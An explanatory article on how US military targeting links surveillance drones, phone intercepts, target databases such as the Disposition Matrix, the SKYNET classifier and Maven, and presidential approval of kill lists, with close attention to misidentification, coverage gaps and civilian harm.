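# Military targeting systems that link surveillance drones, armed drones and target databases

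## What these systems are made of and the terms they use

Military targeting means choosing what or whom to attack, matching a weapon or some other response to the target, and checking the result. Modern armed forces do this by linking surveillance drones and other sensors, databases of people and places, software that sorts the data, people with the authority to approve a strike, and weapons. Soldiers use the term "kill chain" for the sequence from finding a target to striking it and assessing the result.

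The best-known part of the American chain is the Disposition Matrix, a database of terrorism suspects that the National Counterterrorism Center (NCTC), the US government's clearing house for threat data, developed from 2010. Whitlock, Miller and colleagues (2012), who revealed the database in the Washington Post, described a set of contingency plans setting out which agency would do what if a suspect surfaced in a given country. No public evidence indicates that the database picks targets or sends drones after them by itself. The NCTC has no operational capability. The CIA and the military's Joint Special Operations Command carried out the strikes, and only the White House could approve additions to the kill lists. Officials disagreed about whether the matrix was in use, and some told the reporters that it was too cumbersome to implement. In *Kill Lists, the Disposition Matrix, and the Permanent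 War*, the law professor Chesney (2012) described the matrix as a management tool that helped officials carry out an existing policy, and thought the debate should focus on that policy instead. Both accounts date from October 2012, so they don't cover any later changes to the database.

The wider "system" is also a collection of separate tools and organisations. *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018), the US Joint Chiefs of Staff's manual on targeting, states in an appendix on automation that software handles many parts of the process but no single tool covers all of it. The student guide of the Joint Targeting School (2017), where the US military trains its targeting staff, has separate entries in its contents list for six networked computer systems and ten defence organisations that supply intelligence or analysis. Procedure connects them. One office completes a file to an agreed standard, and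 another may then act on it.

### The parts of the chain

Sensors include cameras on drones and satellites, radars, and equipment that intercepts phone and radio signals. Informants and prisoners also supply information. No single source is enough against people who hide among civilians, as Flynn, Juergens and Cantrell (2008) explain in *Employing ISR* (intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance), drawing on special operations in Iraq and Afghanistan. Signal interception can locate a target without showing who it is. Video can follow a man without identifying him, and an informant may know what he intends but not exactly where he is.

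Data links over radio, satellite and cable carry video and reports from the sensors to the analysts, and orders back to the crews.

Databases hold what analysts know or believe about targets. In 2018 the main American one was the Modernized Integrated Database, which the Joint Chiefs of Staff described as the national store for all target lists, no-strike lists of protected places, and the text in target folders. A target folder is a set of web pages containing the intelligence, plans and legal information about one proposed target. Copies of the database update one another continuously across hundreds of points on several networks, so a planner in Florida and a unit in the Gulf can work from the same record, including any errors in it.

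Analysis software ranges from simple programs that calculate which bomb would collapse a given roof to the Maven Smart System, which Palantir built. Maven is central to the US targeting chain in 2026, and it gathers many feeds on one screen and proposes targets. All of this software counts as decision support because it combines data and makes recommendations, while a person gives the order.

Who that person is depends on the operation. In a military campaign, the joint force commander, who is in charge of all the services taking part, holds the authority and can delegate some of it. Intelligence staff build the case for a target, operations staff plan the attack, and judge advocates (military lawyers) advise on whether it is lawful. For strikes on terrorism suspects outside the main battlefields, leaked military documents that The Intercept turned into an illustrated glossary suggest that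 the chain of approval ran up to the president.

The last components are the weapons: missiles on drones, bombs on crewed aircraft, and cruise missiles on ships. An armed drone combines a sensor and a weapon in one aircraft, which may be why people often mistake the whole chain for a single machine.

### Two sequences

US forces work through these parts in one of two standard orders, depending on whether they are hunting individuals or fighting a campaign.

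To target individuals, special operations forces use a cycle called find, fix, finish, exploit, analyse (F3EA). Finding means picking a person out from the civilians around him, usually using a lead from an informant or an intercepted signal. Fixing means establishing exactly where he is, which can involve locating his phone. According to The Intercept, most drone strikes aim at phones, using the SIM card to identify the target, so the method depends on him carrying the phone. Finishing means capturing or killing him. The force then exploits what it has obtained from the operation, such as documents, computers and prisoners, and analysts turn this into leads for the next one.

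Flynn and colleagues regarded the last two steps as the main effort and the strike as a fairly small part of the work. They normally preferred capture to killing because captives can be questioned. In their most famous case, US forces spent more than 600 hours on surveillance and reconnaissance of the network of Abu Musab al-Zarqawi, the leader of al-Qaeda in Iraq, before killing him in an airstrike. Much of this kind of surveillance is used to build a "pattern of life", a record of where someone goes, whom he meets and when.

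Campaigns against an organised enemy run on the joint targeting cycle, which has six phases:

1. The commander sets objectives and issues guidance, including priorities and the criteria for identifying targets.
2. Analysts study the enemy as a group of connected systems (air defence, say, or fuel supply), choose targets within them and open a folder on each. A board then checks that each target fits the commander's guidance, the law of war and the rules of engagement.
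3. Specialists match weapons or other means to each target and estimate the effects. For conventional weapons this includes a collateral damage estimate, a forecast of the harm to civilians and civilian buildings.
4. The commander approves, amends or rejects a prioritised list, and the staff assign forces to it.
5. Units plan their missions in detail, confirm that the earlier decisions still hold, and attack.
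6. Analysts assess what the attack achieved and whether to repeat it.

Although the phases are numbered, several can go on at once. The scheme has lasted. *Joint Targeting* was still on the list of doctrine publications that the Joint Chiefs of Staff (2025) issued that March, and the legal analysis in Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails*, written after the Iran war began in 2026, gives the same six phases.

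The two sequences can lead to different mistakes. A hunt that starts from an unknown face or a phone number can target the wrong man, while a campaign that starts from existing records can have the right coordinates for a building whose use has changed since it was recorded.

### Deliberate and dynamic targeting

Strikes fall into two categories, depending on how much time the staff have to plan them. Deliberate targeting covers targets that the staff know about early enough to research, list and schedule. Dynamic targeting covers targets they find or confirm too late for that, typically within the current 24-hour period of operations.

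The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-60, Targeting*, warns against treating this as the difference between fixed and mobile targets. The planning cycle has room for most mobile targets, and a building can become urgent overnight. The categories also overlap. The Joint Chiefs of Staff distinguish four kinds of target:

| Kind of target | Category | What the staff know beforehand |
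|---|---|---|
| Scheduled | Deliberate | What it is, and when to attack it |
| On-call | Deliberate | What it is and how to attack it, but not when |
| Unscheduled | Dynamic | It is on a list, but nobody planned to attack it in this cycle |
| Unanticipated | Dynamic | Nothing; it is on no list |

Staff plan the attack on an on-call target in advance, but crews normally carry it out by the dynamic method once someone has located the target.

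That method has six steps: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. They all fall within the fifth phase of the joint cycle. They resemble the special forces' sequence, but end with a damage report instead of a search of the site. During the fix step, the force must obtain positive identification, which means reasonable certainty, as the operation's rules define it, that what it has found is a lawful target.

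Under the doctrine, the same general standards of diligence apply to both categories, but in dynamic targeting the staff may know their target in less detail when they strike because they have less time. The intelligence need only meet the "operational and legal requirements" for attacking. For an unanticipated target, somebody has to decide within hours or minutes whether the intelligence meets them.

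### Lists of people and lists of places

What newspapers call a kill list is a list of named people. Agencies propose the names, officials check them against criteria, and the list stays short. Whitlock and colleagues reported that the list for Yemen held between 10 and 15 militants in 2012. The Disposition Matrix is a list of this kind, but it also covers arrest, extradition and trial. Some people killed in campaigns that use these lists were not on any list. In a signature strike, the attackers do not know who their targets are and choose them for what they are doing, such as packing a vehicle with explosives.

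A list of places can be far longer, and an entry moves from one list to the next as staff work on it. It begins as a nomination and becomes a candidate target once its folder meets a set standard. After validation, it goes to the joint target list, or to the restricted target list if a limit applies, such as a ban on a particular munition. The services then nominate targets from these two lists for a given period, and the commander approves a final list in order of priority. The no-strike list names places that international law or the rules of engagement protect, including schools and hospitals, and the Joint Chiefs of Staff state that it "is not a target list".

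The division is rough. Targeting databases once covered only facilities, but they now also cover individuals, organisations, equipment and things that exist only on a network. A general can therefore appear on the same joint target list as his headquarters. But entries for people and buildings go out of date differently. People move, so their locations need constant checking, whereas it is tempting not to check a building's entry at all because the building stays in place.

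### The rules, and the person in the loop

Three rules from the law of war govern every strike, whichever list it came from. Just Security states them in much the terms that military lawyers use:

- Distinction: an attacker may direct attacks only at combatants and military objectives, never at civilians or civilian objects.
- Proportionality: an attacker may not go ahead if the harm to expect for civilians would be excessive in relation to the military advantage.
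- Precaution: those who plan or decide on an attack must do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military one, and must take all feasible precautions to spare civilians.

The third rule applies most directly to software, because people can hand the task of verifying to machines. Two phrases describe how much they have handed over. With a human "in the loop", the system cannot attack until a person approves that attack. With a human "on the loop", the system attacks by itself unless the person watching stops it.

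A decision-support system keeps a human in the loop by definition, but the phrase covers very different levels of involvement. An officer who spends a day on a target folder is in the loop, and so is one who accepts a recommendation after a few seconds. *Joint Publication 3-60* warned in 2018 against relying on automation for targeting expertise. In 2026, The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran* similarly argued that analysts must know when to question a machine's recommendations. Automation bias is the tendency to accept such recommendations without enough checking.

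### From armed Predators to the Iran war

The Clinton administration had no armed drones when it passed up chances to kill Osama bin Laden in the late 1990s. In 2001, after the 11 September attacks, the United States began to fly Predators armed with missiles over Afghanistan; until then, Predators had been surveillance aircraft. Over the next ten years, the CIA and Joint Special Operations Command built separate but overlapping kill lists, and officials who had regarded such lists as an emergency measure came to treat them as permanent. The National Counterterrorism Center (NCTC) began developing the Disposition Matrix in 2010 to supplement both lists and to deal with suspects whom drones could not reach. Whitlock and colleagues found that by 2012 the White House had taken over the review of names from the Pentagon. Its counterterrorism adviser, John Brennan, chaired the meetings, on the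 principle that those who carry out strikes should not run the process.

Software then began to suggest targets. The US military tried early versions of Maven in Somalia, where *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) found that civilian harm rose when the software was introduced, and found no evidence that the software reduced it. In March 2026 the Pentagon made Maven a "program of record", a status meant to secure its funding. The war with Iran had begun on 28 February. Attackers using Maven hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and 13,000 within a month, according to *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026). Steven Feldstein, a former US deputy assistant secretary of state, told O'Connor that forces were using such systems mainly to generate as many potential high-value targets as possible, and that the systems did not address whether more strikes would win the war.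 Other former officials thought the software had largely performed as programmed and that the people behind it might be unable to keep up. By September, Maven had more than 100,000 users, according to *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026).

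## How surveillance drones collect data and where the data goes

The US military's main aircraft for this work is the MQ-9 Reaper, a propeller-driven drone with cameras, radar and missiles. In May 2026 General Kenneth Wilsbach, the Air Force's top officer, told lawmakers that no other aircraft came close to it for strikes in the war with Iran, according to ABC News' *Iran has shot down 30 US Reaper drones, US official says* (2026). The Reaper also carries a range of sensors for signals intelligence, according to Air Combat Command's *Fact Sheet Alphabetical List*, so it can pick up signals from phones and radios. One aircraft can film a man and locate a phone at the same time, but analysts must do a good deal of work to establish whether the phone is his.

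### From the camera to the commander

Two crews fly each MQ-9 Reaper drone mission. The first sits at the airfield and handles take-off and landing over a direct radio link, which works only while the ground antenna has a clear line of sight to the aircraft. After take-off, a second crew, usually in the continental United States, takes over by satellite and flies the rest of the mission. The U.S. Air Force, in *MQ-9 Reaper*, calls this remote split operations. With this arrangement, fewer people deploy abroad, one site can control many flights, and the forward base needs fewer supplies.

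One reason to keep the local crew is the delay in the satellite link. Geostationary satellites, the usual kind for such links, orbit almost 36,000 km above the equator, so the video takes about a quarter of a second to travel up and back down, and the pilot's correction takes just as long to return. Compressing and decoding the video adds to this half-second delay. The delay hardly matters when the aircraft is circling at altitude, but it matters a lot when it is taking off or landing.

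The remote crew is a pilot and a sensor operator, who points the camera. Others watch the same video live. An older U.S. Air Force fact sheet, *MQ-9 Reaper Unmanned Aircraft System*, lists the recipients as "commanders and intelligence specialists at all levels".

Analysts watching the video log events such as a car arriving at 10:40, two men going in and one coming out. They compare these events with intercepts and earlier reports that the drone's crew has no time to read, and tell the crew what they think it is looking at. Their log entries then go into the databases that other staff use to build target folders. Few people will watch the hours of video again, so later staff tend to rely on the log. Someone who opens the folder a month later may read "two armed men" and have no easy way to tell how clear the image was.

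The commander, or an officer with delegated authority, works from a headquarters because the job requires access to a lawyer and a view of the rest of the operation. The drone's feed arrives there along with the analysts' interpretation of it, and the commander does not need to control the aircraft or its camera.

The three jobs can be this far apart because video is easy to copy. A crew can fly only its own aircraft, while analysts with the right language or regional knowledge may serve several operations. They all work from the same video, which can show very little. The Intercept reported that some operators described the view as "looking through a soda straw". Software such as Maven now does some of the video analysis, using the same narrow view.

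### How many aircraft it takes to watch one place

Surveillance planners measure coverage in orbits, where one orbit is continuous coverage of one target, however many aircraft that takes. The number of aircraft depends heavily on how far the target is from the airfield. Some of the best public figures on this come from a secret study by the Pentagon's task force on intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance, which examined lethal missions by Joint Special Operations Command in Yemen and Somalia between January 2011 and summer 2012. The task force circulated the study in 2013, and it leaked in 2015. The Intercept's *Firing Blind* describes its findings.

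In Iraq, more than 80 per cent of operations to capture or kill someone took place within 150 km of an air base. From the main US base in Djibouti, aircraft had to fly about 500 km to reach most targets in Yemen, and the distance to targets in Somalia could exceed 1,000 km.

The rest is arithmetic. Let E be the hours an aircraft can stay up, T the hours it spends flying out and back, and G the hours it needs on the ground between flights. Each flight provides E − T hours over the target, and each aircraft can start a new flight every E + G hours. The number of aircraft per orbit is therefore

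N = (E + G) / (E − T), rounded up.

The basic MQ-9A Reaper can fly for 27 hours and the extended-range version for 34, according to Defense Advancement's *MQ-9A Reaper*. WDEF's *U.S. military has lost 2 more MQ-9 Reaper drones* puts the top speed at about 300 mph (480 km/h). The table uses the basic model and assumes 12 hours on the ground, a figure chosen only for illustration.

| Case | Hours in transit | Hours over target | Aircraft per orbit |
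|---|---|---|---|
| Yemen, 500 km, at top speed | 2.1 | 24.9 | 1.6, so 2 |
| Somalia, 1,000 km, at top speed | 4.1 | 22.9 | 1.7, so 2 |
| Somalia, 1,000 km, at half top speed | 8.3 | 18.7 | 2.1, so 3 |
| Half of every flight in transit | 13.5 | 13.5 | 2.9, so 3 |

Planning for three aircraft is safer than planning for two, because crews don't cruise at top speed and the weight of weapons shortens flights. A standard Reaper system also has three aircraft, with crews for 24-hour operations, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *MQ-9 Reaper*.

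The task force's figures were much worse than those in the top rows of the table. Aircraft could spend half their air time in transit, and three orbits over Yemen took an average of 15 flights a day. That is five flights per orbit, each providing less than five hours of coverage if none overlapped. A Reaper could in principle cover an orbit with about one flight a day. Some of the flights did overlap, but most of the traffic over Yemen in June 2012 was crewed spy planes, which have to return when their pilots tire. The command had only 11 Predators and five Reapers for the whole region that year.

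When aircraft are short, watching one target closely means neglecting another. Before a strike, the command massed several aircraft over one man and stopped watching other people. The military calls such a gap a "blink". If a drone films a man entering a compound, leaves, and returns three hours later in time to film a man walking out, the analysts must either assume he is the same man or start again. The command chronically fell short of its own minimum coverage over Yemen. It had the minimum number of drones its commanders wanted for Somalia only in the summer of 2012, after it added contractor-operated drones in Ethiopia and some unmanned helicopters.

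The military had a motive for giving this account. In 2013 the Obama administration was publicly considering moving most of its drone programme from the CIA to the Pentagon, and the military wanted more bases, more drones, sharper video and better eavesdropping equipment. The study recommended more aircraft. Its "minimum requirements" deserve some suspicion because the military set them, but anyone can check the distances on a map. The admissions of weak intelligence deserve less suspicion than the requirements but more than the distances, because they helped the case for new equipment but also undercut the administration's public claims that the strikes were precise.

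### What a phone's location proves

A mobile phone searches for a nearby tower and identifies itself with a number stored on its SIM card. US drones have carried a device called GILGAMESH, which simulates a tower and forces the target's phone to connect to it. Its operators then use the phone's signals to triangulate a position. In the simplest form of triangulation, they take bearings on a signal from several points along the flight path and find where the lines cross.

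The result shows that a particular SIM card is switched on and in a particular place, but not who is carrying it. People lend phones, sell them, leave them with a brother, or swap SIM cards because they suspect someone is tracking them. Identifying the handset as well can reveal that a SIM card has moved to a different phone, but it doesn't identify the person carrying that phone. The link between a number and a name has to come from another source, perhaps an informant or a voice that somebody recognises, and it may be out of date.

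Michael Flynn, who headed the Defense Intelligence Agency from 2012 to 2014, told The Intercept that signals intelligence was easy to fool and that other sources, such as informants, had to confirm it. He said analysts needed to make sure the person was there, because "what you really intercepted was the phone".

Video can help confirm a person's identity. In Yemen and Somalia, analysts usually located a man by his phone or other electronics, then studied the footage for distinguishing physical characteristics until they were nearly certain who he was. A British intelligence document about targeted killing in Afghanistan mentions clothing and gait. These are weak identifiers unless analysts have good earlier footage for comparison, and only some of the Reapers over Yemen and Somalia had high-definition cameras.

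A pattern of life is a better check, but it takes longer. The British document describes analysts watching a fixed location, following whoever leaves it, and checking whether intercepted signals show a similar pattern. If a man and a phone both leave a house at eight, visit the same market and return at noon, and do the same on the next two days, the match is unlikely to be a coincidence. Over weeks, the record can also show where he sleeps and when he is away from his family. Staff condense this material into "baseball cards", which summarize a person's routine and connections to other people.

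Gaps in drone coverage, known as blinks, do particular harm to records of a person's routine because the missing hours may include a journey that would have proved the analysts wrong. Even with complete coverage, analysts must still decide what the routine means. In Kabul in August 2021, US forces followed an aid worker's car for hours, mistook his errands for preparations for a bombing, and killed ten civilians.

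The checks used in Yemen and Somalia were also less independent than they appear. Signals intelligence made up more than half of the intelligence on targets, and much of it came from foreign governments. Analysts used it to find people, confirm that they were watching the right person, and estimate the harm to civilians. After a strike, drones stayed to monitor whether the target's phone had stopped transmitting. If someone had linked the phone number to the wrong man at the start, that man could still have passed all of these phone checks.

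This inferior material was also scarce. Analysts received 8,900 reports of mobile phone data a month in Afghanistan, 160 in Somalia and 50 in Yemen. A large gap was to be expected because the United States had an army in Afghanistan. Prisoners and captured papers would have given better leads, but 75 per cent of operations in the region were strikes, and after a strike there was typically nobody on the ground to take prisoners or search for papers.

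Foreign partners could fill some of the gaps, but they had their own interests. In one case The Intercept cites, a US strike on a gathering of al-Qaeda figures killed a local governor. American officials complained to the Wall Street Journal in 2011 that the Yemenis had not warned them he was there. "We think we got played," one official said. The Yemeni government disputed the report. The task force treated the shortcomings mostly as a matter of efficiency and gave little attention to the possibility that bad intelligence would get the wrong people killed. A Pentagon spokesperson declined to say what, if anything, had changed because of the study.

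### SKYNET and the arithmetic of rare targets

The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications for the US government, used a programme called SKYNET to try to find unknown people among millions of phones, which is much harder than watching a known person's phone. The Intercept's *SKYNET* (2015) contains the agency's slides, dated 5 June 2012.

NSA analysts started with seven phones that they attributed to couriers for al-Qaeda's senior leaders. They wanted to find others that behaved similarly among about 55 million phone identifiers that had been seen in Pakistan and had not left Pakistan or Afghanistan. The 80 behavioural features they drew on included how many cell towers a phone had used, a rough measure of travel. They trained a random forest, a classifier that combines the votes of many simple decision trees, on six of the couriers' phones and a sample of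 ordinary phones. They then tested whether it could pick out the seventh, and repeated this with each courier's phone held back in turn.

The classifier wrongly flagged 0.18 per cent of the other phones when its threshold was set so that it missed half the couriers. The analysts then expanded the training data with mobile numbers from NSA reports that contained the word "courier", using only phones with "interesting" travel patterns. The false-alarm rate fell to 0.008 per cent.

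Popular Science's *Can The NSA's Machines Recognize A Terrorist?* calculated that 0.18 per cent of 55 million phones is 99,000. The lower rate, 0.008 per cent, gives 4,400. Press accounts sometimes confuse the two rates. SiliconANGLE (2016), for example, paired the lower rate with the higher number of people, an error of more than twentyfold.

An analyst looking at a flagged phone needs to know the chance that it belongs to a courier. This depends on the number of couriers, which the slides don't give. If there are C couriers, the classifier flags C/2 of them, and the chance is C/2 divided by the total number of phones flagged. The table shows the chance for two values of C.

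| False-alarm rate | Phones wrongly flagged | Correct flags if there are 100 couriers | Correct flags if there are 1,000 couriers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.18% | 99,000 | about 1 in 2,000 | about 1 in 200 |
| 0.008% | 4,400 | about 1 in 90 | about 1 in 10 |

Even with the better rate and the more generous guess, nine in ten flagged phones belong to people who aren't couriers. Couriers are so rare that a very small fraction of everyone else still outnumbers them, which statisticians call the base-rate problem. Lowering the threshold to catch the half of couriers the system misses would also flag more innocent people.

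The rates are uncertain. The NSA measured false alarms on 100,000 phones, so 0.008 per cent amounts to eight phones. With a count that small, chance variation means the total across all 55 million phones could be anywhere from about 1,900 to 8,700 false alarms. The miss rate is based on seven couriers, who may not be typical of those the agency had never found. The false alarm rate could also be too high, because the analysts assumed that every randomly drawn phone was innocent, and a few may not have been. According to Privacy International's *NSA SKYNET may have killed thousands of innocent people*, the data scientist Patrick Ball thought the method was flawed because of how the NSA trained the algorithm, and called it "ridiculously optimistic".

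One result in the slides shows how a false alarm can arise. Among phones that had travelled to both Peshawar and Lahore, the one with the highest score probably belonged to Ahmad Zaidan, Al Jazeera's bureau chief in Islamabad. A journalist who reports on militants goes to many of the places their couriers go. The slide also gives his number in TIDE, the US government's central database of terrorist identities, so the presenters may well have regarded the result as a success.

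No public evidence ties SKYNET's scores directly to any strike, and Privacy International's headline goes beyond what the slides support. The NSA called the results preliminary. It found it encouraging that 21 of the 500 highest-scoring phones had already been selected for surveillance, when random choice would have produced fewer than one. A ranking like that could help analysts decide whom to look at next, where a mistake wastes some of their time and intrudes on an innocent person's privacy, but it would be far too unreliable to justify killing someone. Officials had a separate process for approving named targets, and a score would at most have given them a lead.

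### Losses over Iran and cheaper drones

Long surveillance requires an aircraft that can stay overhead without being shot down. General Atomics built the Reaper drone for airspace that the United States already controlled. Yemen's Houthi rebels have shot down 17 US drones over nine years, according to The Washington Times (2026). At least seven Reapers were lost in March and April 2025 alone, according to Defence Industry Europe.

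Iran has done far more damage. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *U.S. military has lost roughly 25% of its Reaper drones* (2026) reported that the military had lost at least 45 Reapers in the war by August 2026, about a quarter of a fleet of some 185. Reapers fly slowly and often low, which makes them fairly easy targets. Some crashed without being fired on, after the communications link to their operators failed. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Aircraft Combat Losses in Operation Epic Fury* (2026) also listed 45 Reapers in October, along with three MQ-1s and a high-altitude MQ-4C Triton. Its Reaper figure comes from the same August reporting, so the total may have risen since.

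At three aircraft per orbit, 45 Reapers could have kept 15 places under continuous watch. The real loss of coverage is probably smaller, because some aircraft in any fleet are always being repaired or used for training. But the military can't simply order more, because General Atomics closed the production line in 2025.

The planned successor to the MQ-9 Reaper is the Massed Modular Aircraft. In September 2026 the Air Force wanted at least 180 of them at about $10 million each, compared with $30 million to $50 million for a Reaper, and accepted that they would be easier to shoot down, according to DefenseScoop's *Air Force moves to accelerate effort to replace MQ-9 Reaper* (2026). In a notice to industry, the Pentagon had called its reliance on the expensive aircraft "unsustainable" against layered air defences, according to Ars Technica's *US seeks cheaper hunter-killer drones after Iran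 destroys $1B worth of Reapers* (2026). Seven companies are to build prototypes, with flight tests planned for late 2028, according to DefenseScoop's *Air Force, DIU usher MMA competition along with 7 new awards* (2026).

The $10 million figure excludes sensors, so the comparison with the Reaper makes the new aircraft look cheaper than it is. It is also unclear what the extra drones will be able to see. If the Air Force spends less on cameras and signals equipment, it could end up with fewer gaps in coverage but poorer images, and analysts would have more hours of video in which they can't tell one man from another.

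## How a person is listed as a target in the Disposition Matrix

Surveillance can identify a suspect, but officials make him a target through an administrative process that is nearly all secret. The public accounts of it come from officials who spoke to the Washington Post in 2012, from the law professor Gregory McNeal, who pieced the procedure together, and from Pentagon slides leaked in 2015. All of them describe the process under Obama. Presidents have since rewritten the rules, but no equally detailed account has emerged of how officials apply the newer ones.

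### What the Washington Post reported

President Obama's decision to close the CIA's secret prisons left officials with what one of them called "a disposition problem". If a suspect turned up beyond the reach of drones in Pakistan or Yemen, they had to improvise. They built the Disposition Matrix to plan in advance how to deal with each suspect. As Whitlock and colleagues described it, the database lists each suspect's biography, location, known associates and organisations, along with ways of dealing with him, such as a sealed indictment, an extradition request, a capture operation or a drone patrol. A former official who worked on it said that if a suspect was in Saudi Arabia, the Saudis would arrest him. If he was travelling to join al-Shabaab, the Somali militant group, the United States could seize him at sea. If he was in Yemen, the United States could kill him or have the Yemenis detain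 him.

Officials cited Ahmed Abdulkadir Warsame as the classic case for using the matrix. US forces captured him off the coast of Yemen in 2011, held him on a ship for two months and then handed him to the Justice Department, which charged him in New York. For a man like him, the matrix would list the naval vessels nearby and the charges that prosecutors should prepare. A person could therefore be listed in the matrix even if no one had approved killing him.

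The matrix put the names from the CIA and Joint Special Operations Command kill lists into one database, but the two lists seem to have stayed separate. The Intercept wrote in 2015 that the CIA reportedly had its own list and its own rules for strikes.

The National Counterterrorism Center (NCTC) had fewer than two dozen analysts working on al-Qaeda in Yemen, while the CIA, the special operations command and US Central Command had hundreds. The NCTC's influence came from being, in a former official's words, "the keeper of the criteria". The White House set the criteria. It might ask for all the al-Qaeda operatives in Yemen who were plotting against Americans in the capital, and the NCTC would pick out the names that fitted. Every three months, analysts from the CIA, the State Department and the special operations command met at NCTC headquarters to review the lists. Names that remained on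 the lists went to the panel of senior officials that John Brennan chaired at the White House. Officials said objections were rare.

Killing people on the lists did not necessarily shorten them, because the lists depended on criteria. Pakistan's army chief asked Admiral Mike Mullen, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, how the United States could still be working through a "top 20" after hundreds of strikes. A former official admitted that the current number four was probably not as good as the number four of seven years earlier, but could still be dangerous.

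The coalition in Afghanistan worked from a far longer list, the Joint Prioritized Effects List, which ranked people from one to four. It had 2,058 names, according to military logs that WikiLeaks released in 2010. In early 2009 NATO's top commander ordered that drug producers be added to it. A German general complained that the order was illegal, and the alliance then had to investigate them case by case. The list was too long for a committee of cabinet deputies to review each name as closely as those on the short lists for Yemen and Pakistan.

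The Post's reporting on the matrix relies largely on anonymous officials, and some later writing about it is inference. McNeal, relying on press reports, thought the matrix had evolved from the database that holds target folders. In Lawfare's *The Politics of Accountability for Targeted Killings*, he also wrote, again based on news stories, that the NCTC reviews the agencies' recommendations before they go to the White House. In The Intercept's account of the leaked slides, the file instead moves up through military commands and does not pass through the NCTC. Nobody has explained publicly how the two routes fit together.

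Gettinger (2015) noted in *The Disposition Matrix* that the Obama administration had never outright acknowledged the database. It is unknown whether the database still exists in 2026, or under what name. Something like it probably does, because a government that still hunts named terrorists has to keep their names somewhere, but this is a guess.

### From a name to a baseball card

McNeal, who teaches at Pepperdine University, worked from doctrine, training documents, press reports and interviews. He fully describes how the procedure should run, but it is harder to tell how closely officials follow it.

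Analysts first treat a group such as al-Qaeda as a network and estimate how much it would lose if a particular man were killed, as McNeal explains in Lawfare's *How to Make A Kill-List*. If he makes bombs, they consider how far his death would disrupt attacks (value), how many others can do his job (depth), how long the group would need to replace him (recuperation) and what he contributes to its ability to fight (capacity). If he is one of ten bomb makers, attacks may soon resume, but the group could still take a long time to replace him. On this reasoning, a junior man with a rare skill can be a more valuable target than his rank suggests. McNeal concedes the drawback that eventually everyone in the group seems to be contributing something.

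McNeal's *Kill-List Baseball Cards and the Targeting Paper Trail*, published in Lawfare, describes how analysts build a folder on a potential target. They fill it with informants' reports and intercepts that mention the man, images and floor plans of places where he is likely to be, a diagram of his contacts and a record of earlier operations against him. They also record what they don't know and ask for intelligence to fill the gaps. The folder shows who approved what at each step, and any concerns about bystanders. Critics worry that the intelligence may be out of date. McNeal replies that staff keep updating the folder and that people who did not collect the material review it.

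The next step is vetting, in which officials from across the government comment on the intelligence and on the case for acting. At a minimum, they consider whether the identification is right, how important the person is, whom else a strike might hurt, whether it would be legal, what intelligence they would lose by killing the person, and what would happen if they took no action. Vetting happens several times, first within agencies and later between them.

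At validation, officials decide whether killing the proposed target would serve national policy, which is separate from whether he is the right man. They confirm the legal authority for the strike, either a covert-action finding or the 2001 Authorization for Use of Military Force (AUMF), in which Congress permitted force against those behind the 11 September attacks. They check that the agency that would carry out the strike has the power to do so. They also weigh the diplomatic damage and the risk that his death will attract more recruits.

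Senior officials then vote to concur, concur with comment, nonconcur or abstain. A nonconcurrence is not necessarily a veto, because the process does not always require unanimity. Any vote other than a plain "concur" signals to the president, or whoever else makes the final decision, that the operation carries more risk.

By this stage a "baseball card", a single PowerPoint slide named after American collectible cards, summarises the folder. It has a colour photograph and lists the person's height, weight, rank, expertise, family ties and links to particular attacks. It may also have a map, a phone number, the man's usual vehicle and a summary of his pattern of life. McNeal could publish only a mock-up, since the real cards are classified. The slide includes the supporting intelligence and explains where it came from, but it has little room for the doubts recorded in the folder. Approvers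 can open the folder or ask questions, but McNeal warns that they may not, because they assume that the earlier steps have removed the doubtful names.

### The president's approval and the 60-day limit

A leaked slide from the Pentagon study that described the shortage of drones over Yemen and Somalia divides the approval into two stages, authorising a target and then acting on the authorisation (The Intercept, *Small Footprint Operations 5/13*, 2015).

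In the first stage, Task Force 48-4, the special operations unit in the region, built the case for targeting the person and combined the baseball card with a plan for the operation. This package then went to the regional military command, the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the defence secretary, the deputies and principals of the National Security Council, and finally the president.

After Obama approved a target, the task force had 60 days to strike. It first needed a low collateral damage estimate and "near certainty" that the man was present. Two forms of intelligence had to support his presence, and none could contradict it. The task force, the regional command and the host country's government all had to agree to the strike. According to The Intercept, the US ambassador and the CIA's station chief also had to approve it. Obama therefore approved each target but not each strike, contrary to earlier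 newspaper reports.

The host government's veto was weaker in practice than on the slide. A former senior Yemeni official said the Americans had almost never coordinated with Ali Abdullah Saleh, Yemen's president until early 2012. Somalia's security minister said the Americans sometimes notified the government before an operation and sometimes during it.

The longer version of the study, The Intercept's *Small Footprint Operations 2/13* (2015), has figures for how long each part took.

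| Part of the process | Shortest | Median | Mean | Longest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developing the target | 0.4 years | 4.8 years | 6.0 years | 22.2 years |
| Getting approval | 0.9 months | 1.2 months | 2.6 months | 9 months |
| Acting on the approval | 1 month | 7.2 months | 8.3 months | 14.2 months |

The mean approval time was 79 days. Excluding the slowest case, which took 274 days, it was 58, the average The Intercept used. Both averages are uncertain because they are based on only ten approved plans. The task force had submitted 24 plans; officials had rejected four and were still considering ten. The study's analysts estimated that including the unfinished cases would double or triple the times.

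The 60-day limit is hard to reconcile with the last row of the table, which shows that the task force took 8.3 months on average to act on an approval, more than four times as long as one authorisation lasted. A former special operations officer told The Intercept that analysts had to rebuild the intelligence case from the start if the 60 days ran out, which could put pressure on them to strike before the deadline. Either renewal was easier than he suggested, or the task force spent much of those eight months seeking renewals. Of 14 men on the approved list in January 2012, 11 were still on it when the study ended.

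### Objective Peckham

One of the study's two worked examples is a man the task force called Objective Peckham. Gallagher (2016), in *Objective Peckham*, identified him as Bilal el-Berjawi, a British-Lebanese man from London, by matching the slide's details with the time and place of el-Berjawi's death.

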